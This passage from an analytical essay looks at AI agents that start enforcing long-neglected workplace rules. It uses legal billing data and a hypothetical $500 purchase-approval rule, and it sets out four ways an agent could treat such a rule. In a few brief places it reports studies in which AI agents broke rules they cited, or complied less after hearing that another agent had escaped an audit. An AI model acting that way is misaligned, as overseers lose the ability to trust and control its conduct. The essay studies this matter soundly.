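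The closest thing to a large real case is in legal billing, where the enforcement is deliberate. Corporate clients give their law firms guidelines on rates, staffing and how to describe the work, and they increasingly use AI to check invoices against them. Elite, which sells billing software to law firms, reports that the share of invoices rejected rose from 11 to 18 percent in 2025. It says that billing quality didn't suddenly decline, and that minor deviations that used to get little attention now often lead to a rejection or a reduction. Firms often can't tell why an invoice was rejected, and many feel "as though the rules changed overnight." The data come from about 400 firms, including roughly half of the Am Law 200, a ranking of the largest American firms (Bacudo, 2026, *AI invoice checks drive law firms' rejection rates up*). Bacudo also expects that firms may have less room to negotiate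 exceptions.

Elite has an interest in worrying law firms about rejections, and its figures don't separate the effect of AI from that of tighter budgets or stricter guidelines. Among users of its own billing system, the average time to payment fell from 62 to 50 days in the same year, so the stricter checks didn't slow payment there. Clients were already enforcing their guidelines to some extent. Above the Law's *In-House Counsel Make Increasingly Arcane Billing Demands And It's Costing Firms Money* (2019) cites an industry report in which every firm had had bills rejected, and 43 percent had 5 to 10 percent of their electronic bills rejected or reduced. The case is fair evidence that automated review can lead to stricter enforcement of a loosely applied rule. It can't show what happens when an organization starts enforcing a rule by accident, because these clients wanted their guidelines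 enforced.

Nobody seems to have published a case in which an AI agent began to enforce a neglected rule on its own and the organization had to respond, so predictions about such cases are untested.

### A $500 limit

Suppose a company requires a manager's signature before anyone places an order over $500. About 300 orders a month qualify. For years staff have ordered first, and managers have signed most of the forms afterwards, on Fridays. The company then hands its purchasing to an AI agent and includes the purchasing manual in the agent's instructions. The agent holds every order over $500 until a manager signs.

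Together, the managers can clear 10 orders a day. Signing on Fridays was quick because there was nothing left to decide, but now they have to read each request and sometimes ask about it. In a month of 20 working days they clear 200 orders and leave 100 waiting, so a new order then waits 10 working days. After six months the queue would be 600 orders and the wait 60 working days, or about three months.

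The queue won't get that long, because someone who needs a $620 pump seal won't wait three months. Staff can respond first, since they don't need permission to split an $800 order into two of $400. Once they split 100 orders a month, the agent holds only 200 and the queue stops growing. It doesn't shrink, so people still wait two weeks and have reason to split more. An agent might notice two orders on the same day from the same person to the same supplier, which a simple price check would miss. If it holds those as well, staff can space the orders out or bypass the agent by phoning the supplier.

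Managers can respond next with blanket approvals. One might sign a standing approval that lets the workshop buy spare parts from two named suppliers, up to $2,000 an order, until December. If approvals like this cover 150 orders a month, the queue shrinks by 50 a month. This can be a sensible way to apply the rule, because the manager considers a kind of purchase once instead of every time. But a manager can also approve the whole queue every morning without reading it, and the records will still show a prior signature on every order.

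Only someone senior can change the rule. Suppose 180 of the 300 orders are for less than $1,000. Raising the limit to $1,000 leaves 120, which the managers can easily handle. Deleting the rule clears the queue at once, but an auditor or funder may expect the company to have such a rule. In that case, the choice depends on how the benefits of having the rule compare with the burden of following it.

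| Response | Orders held each month | Change in the queue | What is left of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | +100 | Managers read every order, later and later |
| Staff split 100 orders | 200 | 0 | Managers never see the split orders |
| Standing approvals cover 150 | 150 | −50 | Managers judge kinds of purchase |
| Limit rises to $1,000 | 120 | −80 | Managers read the large orders |
| Company deletes the rule | 0 | Gone | None |

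The company could also find more signers, but it would need half as much signing time again just to stop the queue from growing.

Unfortunately, staff are likely to respond within days and senior managers only after months. By then the splitting may have made the queue look tolerable, and someone who sees a steady 200 signed orders a month could reasonably conclude that the limit is about right.

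Whether the company loses anything depends on what the signatures did. If managers refuse one order in 100 and the average order is $900, reading 200 orders a month prevents $1,800 of spending each month. Some staff may also not ask for things because they know someone will read the request. The company could get a rough idea by asking managers which of last year's late-signed orders they would have refused.

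### What to look for

A good test would be to install the same agent in every department but let it hold orders in only half of them, chosen at random. In the other half, it would only record which orders it would have held. DiSorbo and colleagues call field experiments of this general kind a crucial next step for research on how AI handles exceptions. Four predictions follow from the earlier cases.

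Trust should fall where the agent holds orders, and it should fall most in departments whose managers used to be lenient. Staff there lose a favor, and they will probably blame the managers more than the agent. Some people dislike working under an AI whatever it does, so departments need to be compared. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers at Luna's shop called the experience "nauseating and disgusting," although Luna had been very patient about lateness. If trust falls just as much where the agent only keeps records, the enforcement isn't the cause.

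The number of orders just under $500 should rise within weeks, most where the queue is longest. Managers and staff interviewed for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* raised a similar concern, that hard controls such as firewalls may lead to workarounds. Staff can also try to persuade an agent, which they couldn't do with older software. Current models are most easily swayed by claims of urgency, so the share of requests containing the word "urgent" should rise too. If neither the order sizes nor the wording changes, this prediction is wrong.

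The share of orders signed in advance should approach 100 percent, while the share that managers refuse should hardly change. That would be means-ends decoupling, because the company would be following its rule without buying more carefully. A clear fall in unnecessary spending would count against this prediction.

Finally, the company is likely to amend or delete the rules its agent applies sooner than the rest of the handbook, which would show in the revision history. Some rules may become firmer and more exact rather than weaker. For example, Onit, a legal software vendor, advises clients to rewrite their billing guidelines with explicit definitions and hard thresholds so that AI can enforce them.

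An organization that needs a rule to satisfy outsiders could also keep it in the handbook but leave it out of the agent's instructions. Comparing the two documents would then show which rules the organization doesn't intend to enforce. Organizations have avoided putting that in writing, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use it against them.

### Where an agent differs from a new principal

A new principal has earned little deference, and an agent has no standing in the workplace at all. One worker interviewed for *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) said some people "don't really like getting told what to do by an agent," and another spoke of being "babysat." An agent also doesn't have to eat lunch with the people whose orders it holds up, and it isn't affected by the embarrassment that makes a human manager go easy or explain herself.

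Enforcement by an agent may also be much less stable. Vincent Peel needed months of supervision and discipline to change the gypsum plant, while a manager can alter an agent's instructions in a minute. If the first week brings many complaints, she can tell the agent on Friday to accept late signatures, and enforcement will have ended by Monday. Judged by how long it lasted, that would be a crackdown and not a recoupling. Being able to reverse course so quickly makes mistakes easy to correct, and many attempts at enforcement by agents may end this way without anyone writing about them. But the standard can also tighten overnight without an announcement, and it can shift even when nobody touches the instructions, because the company has moved to a newer model. Given how widely Okamoto and colleagues' models differed on the same rule, changing the model could matter as much as changing the manager.

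Staff who are angry with an agent have no principal to blame, so they have to look for the person behind it. This was easy at Luna's shop because Andon Labs employed the workers and, as Fortune (2026) reports, had promised that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone." Petersson also said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision. In a large company, the person behind the agent may be a purchasing director whom most staff have never met. She may truthfully say that she never decided to enforce the $500 rule, but that is unlikely to make staff less angry. Line managers can now say that the system won't let them help, which protects them from blame and leaves staff to resist quietly, as they tend to with other software.

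### The text, the custom, the purpose or a person

An agent that encounters a neglected rule could follow any of four things. Suppose someone needs the $620 pump seal on Tuesday, and the manager who has to sign for it is away until Friday.

| What the agent follows | What it does with the order |
|---|---|
| The text | Holds it until Friday |
| The custom | Places it now and collects the signature on Friday |
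| The purpose | Checks that the workshop needs the part and has the money, then places it |
| A person | Asks someone with authority and waits for the answer |

The best argument for applying rules as written is that people can read them. Staff know in advance what the agent will do, and anyone who dislikes the result can press for different wording. DiSorbo and colleagues point out that strictness may also be right where an exception would affect many people later on. But the wording also covers cases its writers never considered, and the people it harms can seldom change it. In the pump example, the pump stands idle until Friday while the company decides whether it intended the rule to apply.

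Following the custom avoids the shock of sudden enforcement. The company has in effect decided, over many years, that late signatures are fine, and people have arranged their work around that. The strongest objection is that an agent can't tell a custom that managers accept from one they would be horrified to discover. Records show that people broke a rule, but usually not whether anyone minded. Some customs are also unfair, such as overlooking lateness in some employees but not others, and an agent that learned them from the records would apply them more thoroughly than people ever did. Models may also be too ready to treat others' violations as permission. Okamoto and colleagues told their models that another company's agent had escaped an audit, and two of the 12 then complied significantly less.

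An agent can avoid enforcing a rule that defeats its own purpose only if it asks what the rule is for, as a good employee would in an unfamiliar case. Training on people's explanations of their decisions makes models better at this. But handbooks seldom give reasons, and a ceremonial rule exists to satisfy outsiders. If a building owner put up No Smoking signs for that reason, an agent serving the owner's purpose would keep the signs up and ignore the smoking. Purposes are also easy to argue about, which helps anyone who wants an exception. Okamoto and colleagues' agents usually cited the rule as they broke it, and letting agents weigh purposes would give them more room to do that.

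Asking a person leaves the decision with someone who can answer for it. The request can also be more precise than the usual instruction to pass on difficult cases. Li and Zhao want the agent to identify the particular fact it lacks and who could supply it. A rule like "escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined" makes clear what the human has to find out, which "Complex cases go to a human" does not. For the pump seal, the agent might ask whether the workshop has money left this month, which a deputy could answer in a minute.

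Asking takes up people's time, which was scarce to begin with. An agent that asks about each of 300 orders recreates the queue. It would do better to ask one question about the rule: last year managers signed most of these orders late, so should the agent hold them from now on? But a manager who gets that question in writing will probably choose the safe answer and confirm the rule, as she would with a human newcomer. Li and Zhao see a similar problem in their own proposal, because lasting records that link failures to names discourage people from being candid about them.

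A trial month would avoid some of this. The agent would process orders as before and only count those it would have held. The company would learn that 300 orders qualify and that its managers can read 200, and it could raise the limit, add signers or amend the rule to allow late signatures before any order got stuck. A month of counting without acting would be hard to defend for a rule that prevents injuries, where enforcing the rule as written is the better default until someone with authority says otherwise. For the $500 rule, the main drawback of a trial is that the auditor could ask to see the count.
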